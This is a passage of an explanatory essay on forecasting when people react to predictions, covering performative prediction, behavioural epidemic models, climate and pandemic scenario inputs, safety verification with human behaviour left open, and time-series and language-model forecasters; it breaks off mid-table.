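Drivers might react more strongly. Suppose an app forecasts a jam on the New Bridge, and everyone believes it and takes the tunnel. The bridge stays clear, so the retrained app forecasts a clear bridge, and everyone returns to it. The forecasts then alternate for ever and are wrong every time. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same kind. (Their theory measures changes in a model's parameters, which drivers never see. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead treats the data as responding to the model's predictions.)

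The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a public forecast in ways that make it wrong. Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that some forecasts would still match the outcome after people had reacted to them, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in a separate paper that year. None of them showed how to find such a forecast efficiently.

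*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a method for forecasting events when people react to the forecasts. The forecaster publishes a series of forecasts, records what happens, and chooses each new forecast to offset past errors in similar cases. The final predictor picks at random among the rules used along the way. Its forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials. The forecaster does not need to know how people react, and their reactions can involve sudden jumps.

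Calibrated forecasts may still be worthless. In Perdomo's example, an event happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less often if it is higher. A predictor that picks at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is 0.25, as high as that of the worst constant forecast. A predictor that always forecasts 0% has an error of only 0.01, because its forecast causes the event to happen just 1% of the time.

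The method also needs many trials in which people react to a given forecast in the same way. A government about to announce its first lockdown has had no such trials. And if people learn how the forecaster works, their reactions may change, which brings back Lucas's problem.

### Epidemics

When deaths rise in an epidemic, people stay at home and see fewer others, which reduces later deaths. Standard epidemic models leave this out. They divide a population into people who are susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, recovered or dead, and calculate

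new infections per day = β·S·I/N

where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number of infectious people and N the living population. The transmission rate β combines how many contacts people have with the chance that a contact passes on the disease, and it stays fixed.

Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, compared this model with three in which transmission falls as deaths rise. The simplest uses the formula

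β(t) = β₀·exp(−ζ × deaths per day)

Here β₀ is the transmission rate before anyone reacts, and ζ measures how strongly people react to deaths. If ζ is 0.01, 10 deaths a day reduce transmission by about 10%, and 100 deaths a day reduce it by 63%. If each case would at first infect three others, infections stop growing when deaths reach about 110 a day, because transmission has fallen to a third. If people kept their contacts fixed, infections would stop growing only once two thirds of the population were no longer susceptible. The feedback also slows the decline after the peak, because people resume their contacts as deaths fall.

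Pant and colleagues fitted the models to daily COVID-19 deaths in 19 American states and Washington, D.C., from March to July 2020. Each of the three feedback models fitted better than the fixed one in at least 18 of the 20 places. In Ohio, one of them reduced the squared error from 6.9% to 0.6% of the summed squares of daily deaths.

The fixed model also gave misleading estimates. In all 20 places, its estimate of how many people each case would infect in a population without immunity was lower than the feedback model's, by a median of 1.26 people. Its estimate of the share of the population that would eventually catch the disease was higher, by a median of 3 percentage points and by as much as 7.9. Both differences arise because an epidemic in the fixed model can slow down only by running out of susceptible people. Fitting that model to a peak that people's caution helped to cause therefore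 requires a less contagious disease and more infections. The fixed model made the same two errors when Pant and colleagues tested it on artificial data from a feedback model, for which they knew the true values.

This is strong evidence that behaviour shaped the first wave, but weaker evidence about forecasting. The feedback models have an extra parameter and include the fixed model as a special case, so they should usually fit past data at least as well. Pant and colleagues did not test forecasts, although they cite two earlier studies in which models with behavioural feedback did better on data not used to fit them. Their formula also cannot separate voluntary caution from obedience to government orders. The fixed model did better in two places, including New York, where people changed their behaviour a great deal.

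Forecasters would also have to estimate people's reaction during the epidemic. In *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024) found in simulations that first-wave data gave biased estimates of the reaction, even when the data were accurate and the model had the right structure. The simulated people reacted with a delay about as long as the wave. Forecasters may therefore be unable to estimate the reaction properly until the first wave is over, although they need the estimate during it.

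### What a predictor has to represent

The epidemic formula is a response function, level 2 on the ladder of human models. It represents the reactions of millions of people with one number, ζ, without modelling their beliefs. It is useful because it includes the condition that changed. A response function relating people's contacts to the weather would not have helped in March 2020, even if it had worked well before.

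The effect of a condition sometimes depends on how long people expect it to last. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax credits affect business investment, assuming that firms regard every credit as permanent. Lucas considered a credit that lasts for a year on average and returns after about five. He calculated that introducing it would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit of the same size, because firms would hurry to invest before it lapsed. He thought more realistic delays would make the ratio somewhat smaller. A response function based only on the size of the credit would miss this difference, so a predictor would need to represent how long firms expect the credit to last.

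A forecaster still would not need to represent any particular manager's mind. Lucas assumed *rational expectations*, meaning that firms' expectations match the policy the government actually follows. A forecaster can then work out the expectations from the policy, much as a traffic planner who assumes Wardrop equilibrium can predict routes without asking what drivers believe. The assumption is reasonable when the policy is stable and firms understand it. Lucas thought that if a government acts without a recognisable pattern, people's responses will be unpredictable too.

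Modelling individual decision-makers matters most when the forecaster has to predict the policy itself, such as whether a particular governor will close the schools next week. Epidemiologists often avoid that problem, as those in the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub do, by assuming a policy and predicting only how the epidemic would develop under it.

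## Supplying human decisions as scenario inputs

A forecaster who cannot predict a decision can assume one and work out what would follow. A planner who prepares one forecast for an open port and another for a closed one is doing this, and the assumed strike is a *scenario input*. Let h be the decision, or a path of decisions over several years, and let X be everything else the forecaster knows. An ordinary forecast of an outcome Y combines two parts:

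p(Y | X) = Σ p(h | X) × p(Y | X, h)

The sum runs over every decision h that people might make. The first factor is a prediction about people, and the second gives the outcome for each decision. A scenario forecast contains only the second factor, because someone supplies h as an input.

The log loss for predicting h and Y together is −ln p(h|X) − ln p(Y|X,h), and a developer who supplies h as an input trains the predictor on the second term alone. In the port example, knowing the dockers' decision reduced the loss by 0.5 nats. A predictor that receives the decision as an input gets this reduction without having to predict the decision, so training no longer rewards it for representing the union's leaders. It may still need to represent the people who react to the strike, such as importers.

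### Observing a decision and setting it

Past data show what happened when people chose a course of action. That can differ from what would happen if someone imposed the same action, because people choose in response to their circumstances.

Suppose that half of all outbreaks of a disease are severe. Officials close the schools in 80% of severe outbreaks and in 20% of mild ones. The average number of hospital admissions is as follows:

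| | Schools open | Schools closed |
|---|---|---|
| Severe outbreak | 900 | 600 |
| Mild outbreak | 300 | 200 |

Closing the schools cuts admissions by a third, whether the outbreak is severe or mild. But in the records, cities that closed their schools averaged 520 admissions, because 80% of their outbreaks were severe, while cities that kept them open averaged 420. If a government closed the schools in every outbreak, the average would be 400, and if it never closed them, 600.

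Writing z for the severity of the outbreak, the two calculations are

observing h: p(Y | h) = Σ p(z | h) × p(Y | h, z)
setting h: p(Y | do(h)) = Σ p(z) × p(Y | h, z)

The notation do(h), for setting the decision h, comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The only difference between setting the decision and observing it is that setting it does not change the odds of a severe outbreak.

A predictor trained on these records, with no data on severity, would forecast 520 admissions after a closure. That forecast is right for someone who knows only that the schools have closed, but it would badly mislead a mayor who is deciding whether to close them. The figure also depends on the officials' habits, and would fall to 400 if they started closing schools at random. In effect, the predictor has learned how officials respond to an outbreak and treats a closure as evidence of how severe the outbreak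 is. Supplying a decision as an input therefore avoids modelling the decision-makers only if the predictor treats the decision as set from outside.

One remedy is to include severity in X, since the table gives the correct answer to both questions once severity is known. Another is to collect data in which decisions were made at random. A third is to build the model from known mechanisms instead of past decisions.

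Retailers meet the same problem when they forecast sales from planned prices. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural forecaster that researchers at Oxford and Google published in 2019, has separate inputs for facts known in advance, such as next month's promotions. The prices in the Walmart competition were an input of this kind. The forecaster need not predict managers' decisions, because the managers can provide them. But if managers have usually discounted ice cream during heatwaves and the forecaster has no weather data, it will attribute sales caused by the heat to the discount, and will overestimate sales for a discount in a cool week. A retailer can avoid this by varying some prices at random.

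### Emissions in, temperature out

Climate projections are the most developed use of scenario inputs. Climate modellers take several emissions pathways as given and simulate how the atmosphere, oceans and land respond to each, rather than trying to predict how much carbon dioxide people will emit by 2100. The difference between observing an input and setting it matters little here, because the simulations rest mainly on physical laws, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whatever led people to emit it.

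This arrangement makes it possible to measure how much of the uncertainty comes from the scenarios. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, compared temperature projections from 15 climate models, each run with three emissions scenarios. They split the variance of the projections into three parts:

total = internal variability + model uncertainty + scenario uncertainty

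Internal variability is the climate's natural fluctuation. Model uncertainty is how much results differ between climate models given the same emissions, and scenario uncertainty is how much the average results differ between emissions scenarios.

For the first decade ahead, internal variability accounted for 40–60% of the total uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, disagreement between models dominated almost everywhere. Scenarios contributed very little for about the first 30 years, because future emissions affect temperature only after a delay. By the ninth decade, scenarios were the largest source of uncertainty over much of the globe, though not at high latitudes.

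Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, repeated the exercise with newer models. CMIP, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, organises rounds of simulations in which many groups run the same scenarios. The table shows the share of uncertainty in local temperature, averaged over the globe, for the fifth and sixth rounds.

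| Decade | Scenarios, CMIP5 | Scenarios, CMIP6 | Models, CMIP5 | Models, CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 31% | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| 2045–2054 | 65% | 26% | 26% | 65% |
| 2085–2094 | 74% | 54% | 24% | 45% |

The scenario share grows with the horizon in both CMIP5 and CMIP6, but its size differs greatly between them. Lehner and colleagues give two reasons. The CMIP6 models disagree more with one another, which leaves a smaller share for the scenarios. CMIP6 also uses historical emissions up to 2014, whereas the CMIP5 scenarios begin to diverge after 2005. For local rainfall, the choice of scenario hardly matters in most places at any time this century.

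These percentages depend on which scenarios the modellers chose to run. Suppose four scenarios lead to 2, 3, 4 and 5 °C of warming, and all other sources of uncertainty have a combined variance of 1. The scenarios' variance is 1.25, or 56% of the total. If the modellers drop the highest scenario, the scenarios' variance falls to 0.67, or 40% of the total, even though knowledge of the climate hasn't changed.

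A large scenario share does not imply strong predictive pressure either, because today's data may reveal very little about people's emissions in the 2080s.

### Seven pathways for the current round

The scenarios for CMIP7, the current round, appear in Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. Simulations are expensive, so the set has only seven:

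| Scenario | Course of events |
|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy, and emissions are as high as plausible |
| High-to-Low | As High until the second half of the century, then a rapid fall to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Medium | Governments keep the policies they had in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
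| Low | Warming probably stays below 2 °C but does not return to 1.5 °C this century |
| Very Low | Warming exceeds 1.5 °C by as little as plausible and returns to it by 2100 |
| Low-to-Negative | Cuts begin later than in Very Low, warming overshoots further, and net removal of greenhouse gases brings it back down |

Van Vuuren and colleagues expect the world in 2100 to be between about 1.5 °C and almost 3.5 °C warmer than in 1850–1900. The actual range could be wider, because the climate may respond more or less strongly than expected. According to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of modelling groups, warming could still exceed 4 °C.

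Human decisions enter a climate model only as emissions and land use. A rich world with clean technology and a poor one with little industry might emit the same amount, and the model would project almost the same climate for both. Van Vuuren and colleagues therefore call the social story behind each scenario illustrative, and encourage other researchers to combine the climate results with different stories.

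Teams model human decisions before running the climate simulation. They use *integrated assessment models*, which link the economy, energy and land use, to turn each description into the yearly emissions that the simulation takes as input. These models contain many response functions, such as one for how fast companies switch fuels when prices change. Their output also depends on the *discount rate*, which sets how much less a future cost counts than a present one and so affects when emissions fall.

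All seven scenarios also assume that climate change has no effect on society. The designers left those effects out because other researchers will use the simulations to estimate them. But this is like assuming in an epidemic model that people never react to deaths. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption matters most in the High scenario, where people would have the most warming to react to. A world that warmed by 3.5 °C might change its policies, or become too poor to emit so much.

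### Whether scenarios need probabilities

None of the seven scenarios has a probability, and climate researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about whether scenarios should have one. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 emissions scenarios without saying which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people must know how likely warming is before they can combat it. As the IPCC (2007) summarised the objection, users without probabilities would pick a scenario arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely.

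Treating the scenarios in the current set as equally likely can be misleading. Three of the seven explore the temperatures in the Paris climate agreement, so together they would get a 43% chance, merely because the designers wanted more detail at the low end. *Climate scenarios probabilities maximum entropy and indirect elicitation*, which does estimate probabilities, finds only a small chance of meeting the Paris target.

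A decision can also imply a probability that nobody has stated. Suppose a harbour authority can spend £10 million on a sea wall that would prevent £100 million of damage if emissions follow the High path, and would otherwise be useless. On average, the wall pays for itself only if the High path has a probability above 10%, so the authority acts as though the probability is above 10% if it builds the wall and below 10% if it doesn't. The IPCC reports Schneider's similar argument that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers inevitably will, without the experts' techniques for controlling bias. EDHEC's *Why we need climate scenario probabilities and how to get them* makes the case for investors, arguing that a portfolio manager should have an opinion on how serious a one-point move in interest rates would be, but has little basis for judging the odds of different climate futures.

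Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the 2000 scenarios, disagreed. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Their main point was that uncertainty about human choices is different in kind from uncertainty about a physical quantity. Better measurements can narrow down the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide because it has a definite value, but emissions in 2080 depend on choices that nobody has made yet.

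Van Vuuren and Riahi (2014) draw a similar contrast in a set of slides. Physical relationships that held in the past will hold in the future, so researchers can derive probabilities from the historical record, but society might come to follow different rules. The slides also list *reflexive* uncertainty, which arises when a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a forecast that emissions will probably be high might lead governments to cut them.

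Probabilities for human decisions over the twenty-first century are hard to justify because forecasters cannot check them against many similar cases, as they can with election odds, and because experts disagree about which model of society to use. According to the IPCC, its previous assessment's lead authors unanimously held that no method of assigning probabilities to a century-long climate forecast was accepted widely enough to pass review. These practical problems are a better objection than reflexivity or the fact that the choices lie in the future, neither of which rules out probabilities by itself. A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions to a forecast, and people give useful odds on elections, which also depend on future choices.

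The disagreement is smaller if one considers who will use the projections. A government choosing its own climate policy needs to know what each policy would do, not how likely it is to choose each one. The harbour authority has no influence over global emissions, so it needs probabilities for what others will decide. Most users are in between, since even the largest countries control only part of the world's emissions and have to guess at the rest.

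Someone who distrusts all the available probabilities can look for plans that do reasonably well in every scenario. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), a letter about climate risk, recommends taking necessary steps now in a way that allows for changes later. The harbour authority might build a low wall on foundations strong enough to support a higher one. This reduces but does not remove the need for probabilities, because stronger foundations cost money and the authority must decide how extreme a future to allow for.

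The designers of the CMIP7 set make such a judgement too. They decline to give probabilities, saying that the existing methods require subjective choices that researchers do not widely share. But they require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood. They therefore rejected emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5, the highest scenario in CMIP6, citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends. *Climate scenarios probabilities maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* also gives a low probability to a warming influence as strong as that of SSP5-8.5, but advises researchers not to neglect it in studies of extreme outcomes. The designers have therefore made a rough prediction about people, sorting scenarios into plausible and implausible instead of giving each a probability.

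### Interest rates and solar panels

Central banks are an unusual case because the most important human decision in their forecasts is their own choice of interest rates. The Bank of England usually bases its main inflation forecast on the rates that financial markets expect. If the forecast shows inflation at 3% in two years, against a target of 2%, readers can infer that rates may need to be higher than markets expect. If the bank then sets rates higher than markets expected and inflation falls to 2%, the forecast has still been useful. Comparing the 3% forecast with the 2% outcome would not be a fair test, because the forecast assumed lower rates.

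Interest rates also provide a real example of the difference between observing a value and setting it. In many statistical models of past data, prices rise after a central bank raises rates, although higher rates should restrain prices. Economists call this the price puzzle. A common explanation is that central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so the inflation they foresaw appears in the models as an effect of the rate rise. A correct forecast for a given interest rate must also account for how households and companies will respond to it, and Lucas warned that these responses may change with their expectations.

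The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes scenarios in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. The main scenario has usually taken governments' existing or announced policies as fixed. In the 2010 edition's main scenario, the world reached 180 gigawatts of solar power in 2024. The world actually passed that figure around the start of 2015 and had roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. For years, new editions showed annual installations staying roughly level, but installations kept growing.

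The agency's defence is that its scenario describes what would follow from certain policies, not what will happen, and that governments went on to adopt stronger policies. This is a fair reply to anyone who simply compares the scenario with what happened, but it can explain only part of the error. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s, and companies and households bought far more of them as a result. Even with policy fixed, the agency's models had to predict how fast manufacturers would cut costs and how buyers would respond. Running the 2010 model again with the policies that governments actually adopted would separate errors about policy from errors about these responses. If the model still gave far too little solar power, the fault would lie in how it represented manufacturers and buyers.

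### How the pandemic scenarios turned out

Researchers have evaluated a large set of scenario forecasts from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub by judging the assumptions separately from the models. The Hub began work in December 2020. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 3 to 12 months under the same assumptions, and the organisers combined the results.

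Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two values of one uncertain factor with two values of another. For example, the organisers might assume that vaccine coverage would reach either 70% or 80%, and that a new variant would spread either somewhat or much more easily. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, counted a pair of assumptions as successful if the true value fell between them. If the assumptions changed from week to week, the true value had to fall between them for at least half of the period.

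They could check 19 pairs of assumptions from 14 published rounds, and 14 were successful. Sorting their results by subject gives this table:

| Subject of the assumptions | Pairs checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine coverage | 11 | 6 |
| Known variants and immunity | 8 | 8 |
| Restrictions on contact | 0 of 3 | |
| Possible future variants | 0 of 4 | |

The organisers' assumptions were less accurate for vaccine coverage, which depends largely on people's decisions, than for the biology of variants they already knew about. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers' estimates of a variant's properties are uncertain and so easier to match. Assumptions about restrictions, the most direct human input, were impossible to check because there were no suitable data on what happened.

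But the virus was the main reason the scenarios diverged from reality. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the organisers had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Specifying human decisions as inputs did not account for these variants.

To test the models themselves, Howerton and colleagues selected the scenarios closest to events and left out the weeks after an unanticipated variant took over, which kept 31% of the projections. In the combined projections, ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so about 79% of the time. The rate for the typical single model was only about 40%, so combining the teams' results corrected much of their overconfidence. On a score that penalises both misses and wide ranges, the combined projections were 39–58% better than assuming that the current level would continue.

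The Hub's projections were worse than ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead, by 41% for hospital admissions and 104% for deaths. This is unsurprising because the forecasts used much more recent data. But picking the best scenarios afterwards gave the Hub an advantage that the forecasters lacked.

The scenarios closest to reality gave the best projections in only 24 of 42 comparisons. They should have done so more often if the models were good and the assumptions were the main source of error. In the other 18 comparisons, scenarios with less accurate assumptions gave projections that were at least as good, so different errors must sometimes have cancelled out.

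Changes in people's behaviour may explain some of those errors. The Hub missed the timing and size of the Delta wave in 2021, although its assumptions about how easily Delta spread were right. Howerton and colleagues list several likely causes, including a change in behaviour during the quiet early summer. The projections for the first Omicron wave were much better, and the researchers note that behaviour was relatively stable then. Vaccine coverage was an input in many rounds, but the teams still had to model how much people would mix.

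### Leaving behaviour open in a verified model

A designer who doesn't trust any particular assumption about people can require a system to be safe under every such assumption. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to powerful AI and proposes giving an AI system three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a reliable bound on the risk that it doesn't.

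They expect that the world model will often have to cover human behaviour. They doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to understand, and note that an accurate one would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. Their suggestion is to leave behaviour *nondeterministic*. The world model then specifies a set H of things each person might do, without saying how likely they are, and the verifier checks the specification for every one:

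P(harm | action, h) ≤ limit, for every h in H

With a predictive model of people, the verifier could check the average risk instead:

Σ p(h) × P(harm | action, h) ≤ limit

The worst case in a set is at least as bad as the average, so the first test is stricter. It needs no probabilities, but it makes the system more cautious.

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian standing 1.4 metres from its path. If H contains only walking, at up to 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian needs at least a second to get in the way. Assume the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared without delay, and ignore its length. If the car is less than a second away when the pedestrian sets off, it passes in time, but if it is further away, it has to be able to stop. At v metres per second it stops within v²/12 metres, and in the worst case it has v metres to do so, so it is safe at up to 12 metres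 per second, or 43 km/h.

If H also contains running at 4.2 metres per second, the pedestrian needs only a third of a second, and the car's limit falls to 14 km/h. If the pedestrian might be standing at the edge of the car's path, the car cannot pass at all. These limits are the same whether one pedestrian in ten runs into the road or one in a million.

To make the car useful, its designers would have to remove some behaviour from H, and this requires knowledge of people. It includes facts about human bodies, such as that nobody runs at 15 metres per second, and facts about what people want and believe, such as that adults who have seen a car rarely run in front of it. The boundary of H is therefore also a model of humans, though people can write it down and inspect it.

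The drawback would be much greater for a system that advised a central bank or ran a power grid. If H included every way the public might react, it would include bank runs and sabotage, and perhaps no action would pass the test. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining strict models of engineered parts, such as sensors, with weaker models of social phenomena. The guarantee would then be weaker for the outcomes that depend most on what people do.

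People may also do something outside H. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If people had a 0.1% chance of acting outside H on any day, a guarantee for a year would hold with a probability of only about 69%. That chance could also change over time. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them.

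For Kumar and Garrabrant's purposes, the proposal has another gap: it covers what the world model contains, but not how developers produce the AI system that the verifier checks. That system could have learned a detailed model of people from its training data. It would still have that knowledge after verification, although the proof would limit what it could do with it, to the extent that the world model and the specification were correct.

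### How human models return

In Kumar and Garrabrant's example, engineers want an AI system to design a city's transit network. They could try to avoid modelling people by giving the system, as a scenario input, a table of how many passengers want to travel between each pair of districts at each hour, and asking for the network that carries them fastest. The system would need no information about why anyone travels.

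A new line changes the table of journeys, because people take jobs they could not reach before and shops open near the stations. A network that was ideal for the original journeys may be overcrowded within a few years. The engineers could add a response function that relates journeys to travel times, but the system would then contain a level-2 human model. Preparing a different table for each possible network would require them to predict people's reactions themselves, for more networks than they could ever consider.

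Climate models that take emissions as a scenario input can largely avoid modelling human decisions, because most of what happens after the emissions is physics. In the pandemic, people's behaviour continued to affect infections after the modellers had fixed vaccine coverage. Nearly everything between the interest rate and inflation is somebody's decision. Scenario inputs therefore do the most to reduce the need to model human decisions when people act only at the start of the causal chain.

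If a system learns from data, its predictions can also reflect human reactions that nobody supplied as inputs. In 2020, governments imposed lockdowns at about the same time as frightened people began to stay at home. A predictor trained on that period, with lockdowns as an input, would probably attribute some of the voluntary caution to the official orders. Its estimate of a lockdown's effect would then depend on the fear people felt in 2020, and it would predict the same caution from a lockdown in a year when nobody was afraid.

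Somebody must also choose the scenarios. If governments have three options in each of ten decades or policy areas, there are 59,049 possible combinations, and a climate model can run only a handful. The CMIP7 designers narrowed the possibilities through several rounds of review, with an advisory group of about 80 people, and they describe plausibility as a subjective judgement. Having people make these choices helps keep human models out of an AI system, because people already understand other people. If developers asked the system to select a few plausible scenarios instead, it would need at least a rough version of p(h | X), the prediction of human decisions that scenario inputs were supposed to make unnecessary.

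## Forecasters trained on text and forecasters trained on numbers

Developers who want to keep a predictor from modelling humans can also restrict its training data. Text is probably the richest source of information about people, because they write about what they believe, want and plan. A forecaster trained only on numbers gets none of this, but unlike STEM AI, which developers would train only on abstract problems, it still makes predictions about the real world. The accuracy it loses without text therefore gives some idea of how much useful prediction depends on detailed human models.

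### Forecasting an unfamiliar series

Forecasters used to fit a new model to each dataset. A *time-series foundation model* is a single neural network that is trained on a large, varied collection of time series and can then forecast new ones without retraining. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this initial training pre-training and describes how users can then fine-tune the model for a particular task. Benchmarks often skip fine-tuning to test how well a model forecasts series outside its training data.

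To forecast next week's bicycles on the Fremont Bridge, a user could give such a model the past counts and nothing else. The model typically rescales the counts, divides them into short stretches called *patches*, and processes the patches much as a language model processes words. For each future day it predicts several *quantiles*. The 90% quantile, for example, is a number that the true count should stay below nine times in ten. If the model predicts q for the quantile at level α and the actual value is y, the loss is

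α·(y − q) if y is above q
(1 − α)·(q − y) if y is below q

If the model's 90% quantile is 5,000, a count of 5,100 gives a loss of 90 and a count of 4,900 gives a loss of 10. The average loss is therefore lowest when the count exceeds the predicted quantile one time in ten.

None of this depends on what the numbers measure. After rescaling, a series of bicycle counts may look much like a series of megawatts, so the model cannot apply any facts about cyclists. The network doesn't need a special design either. According to Red Hat Research Quarterly, PatchTST-FM, a generic transformer trained only on public data, matched or beat leading specialised models on the GIFT-Eval and TIME benchmarks.

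Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built TIME from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) tests newer models, including TimesFM 3.0, on GIFT-Eval and other data. The table gives each method's error divided by that of a *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. For example, it uses last Tuesday's count as the forecast for next Tuesday. The GIFT-Eval figures are simple averages over eight categories of short-term forecasts.

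| Method | GIFT-Eval, short-term | TIME |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 (Google) | 0.63 | |
| Toto 2.0 (Datadog) | 0.64 | |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| TimesFM 2.5 (Google) | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Moirai 2 (Salesforce) | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repeat the last value | 1.09 | |
| Extend a straight line | 1.52 | |

The best models' errors are about a third smaller than those of the seasonal naive forecast. TimesFM 3.0 came first in at least five of the eight categories in every set of tests, but its average lead over Toto 2.0 is under 2%. The statistician Rob Hyndman warns in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* that a model with a small lead on a leaderboard may be the wrong choice if it takes ten times as long to run or does badly on genuinely new data.

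The scores may also overstate how useful the models are. Qiao and colleagues removed series that a statistical test could not distinguish from pure noise, so the average gain would probably be smaller across everything a company might want to forecast. They also found that the models tend to predict a nearly flat line when a series varies a lot. A flat line can score well while missing every spike, and many human events, such as concerts and panics, appear in data as spikes.

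Models that receive only numbers can fail to predict the effect of Christmas. In the TIME tests, Chronos-2 could use up to 8,192 past values and received no dates. For hourly data, that covers 341 days, so the input for a forecast made on 24 December would not include the previous Christmas. Chronos-2 can take extra inputs, so a user could fix this without any text by adding a column of zeros and ones that marks public holidays.

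### Weather as a control

Weather forecasting is a useful control case because it doesn't involve predicting human behaviour. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that Remi Lam and colleagues described in *Science* in 2023, learned from 39 years of reconstructed weather records. It uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead, then repeats the step with its own predictions to forecast up to ten days ahead. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

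Similar models can forecast hurricanes, and the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since 2025. AFP reported in November 2026 that a newer Google DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

A system can therefore make valuable predictions about the real world without modelling human decisions. Those decisions do affect weather data. In spring 2020, for example, airlines grounded much of their fleets, and forecasters lost many of the readings that aircraft normally send. But a model of airline schedules would barely improve a forecast of a storm's path. A forecaster would need to model human decisions to predict how many residents will leave before the storm arrives.

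The TIME results allow a comparison between physical and human series. These are the errors of Chronos-2, again as a fraction of the seasonal naive forecast's:

| Series | Main source of variation | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces in Singapore car parks | People | 0.48 |
| Road traffic in Finland | People | 0.54 |
| Ocean currents off Australia, hourly | Physics | 0.65 |
| Electricity use by businesses | People | 0.66 |
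| Electricity prices | People and weather | 0.67 |
| Wind and weather in north-east China | Physics | 0.72 |
| Weather in Singapore | Physics | 0.74 |
| Solar power in Australia | Physics | 0.84 |
| Cryptocurrencies | People | 0.99 |

Forecasters trained only on numbers beat a repeat of the last cycle by the most for car parks and traffic, where people follow routines. They beat it by the least for cryptocurrencies, whose traders have a strong incentive to remove predictable price changes. If ignorance of people were these forecasters' main weakness, their gains for car parks and traffic should be smaller than for series that don't depend on people. The comparison is rough, because repeating the last cycle works better for some series than for others.

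Qiao and colleagues made a similar distinction when they used a language model to help choose how far ahead the forecasting models should predict. They told it that traffic and electricity use can support longer horizons because they follow a weekly routine, while wind is chaotic. People's routines can therefore make a series easier to predict than the weather.

This comparison doesn't show how much text would improve the forecasts. A model could halve a naive forecast's error for a car park and still fail to predict a closure that the local newspaper had announced.

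### Questions about named people

A model trained only on numbers has almost nothing to work from on some forecasting questions. Whether a particular company will file to sell shares by March, for example, depends on a decision its directors may never have faced before. In *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, Hsieh, Fu and Chen (2024) distinguish *statistical* forecasting, which works well when data are plentiful and conditions stable, from *judgmental* forecasting, which uses knowledge and intuition when data are sparse or conditions volatile. Language models can attempt both, because their training text covers people, companies and governments, and they can search for recent news.

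In April 2024, Hsieh and colleagues tested language-model agents on 201 prediction-market questions due to resolve within two weeks. The agents could search the web and run calculations. Their forecasts were judged by the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. GPT-4o alone scored 0.210, a single agent built on it scored 0.180, and the median of three agents scored 0.169, about the same as the market's 0.172. Since the agents used the same underlying model as GPT-4o alone, their advantage came from current information, calculation and a different way of reasoning, not from learning more about people in training.

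Stronger systems now compete with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest that the forecasting website Metaculus ran between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome, so one point is a hundredth of a nat.

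| Season | Professionals' average lead per question |
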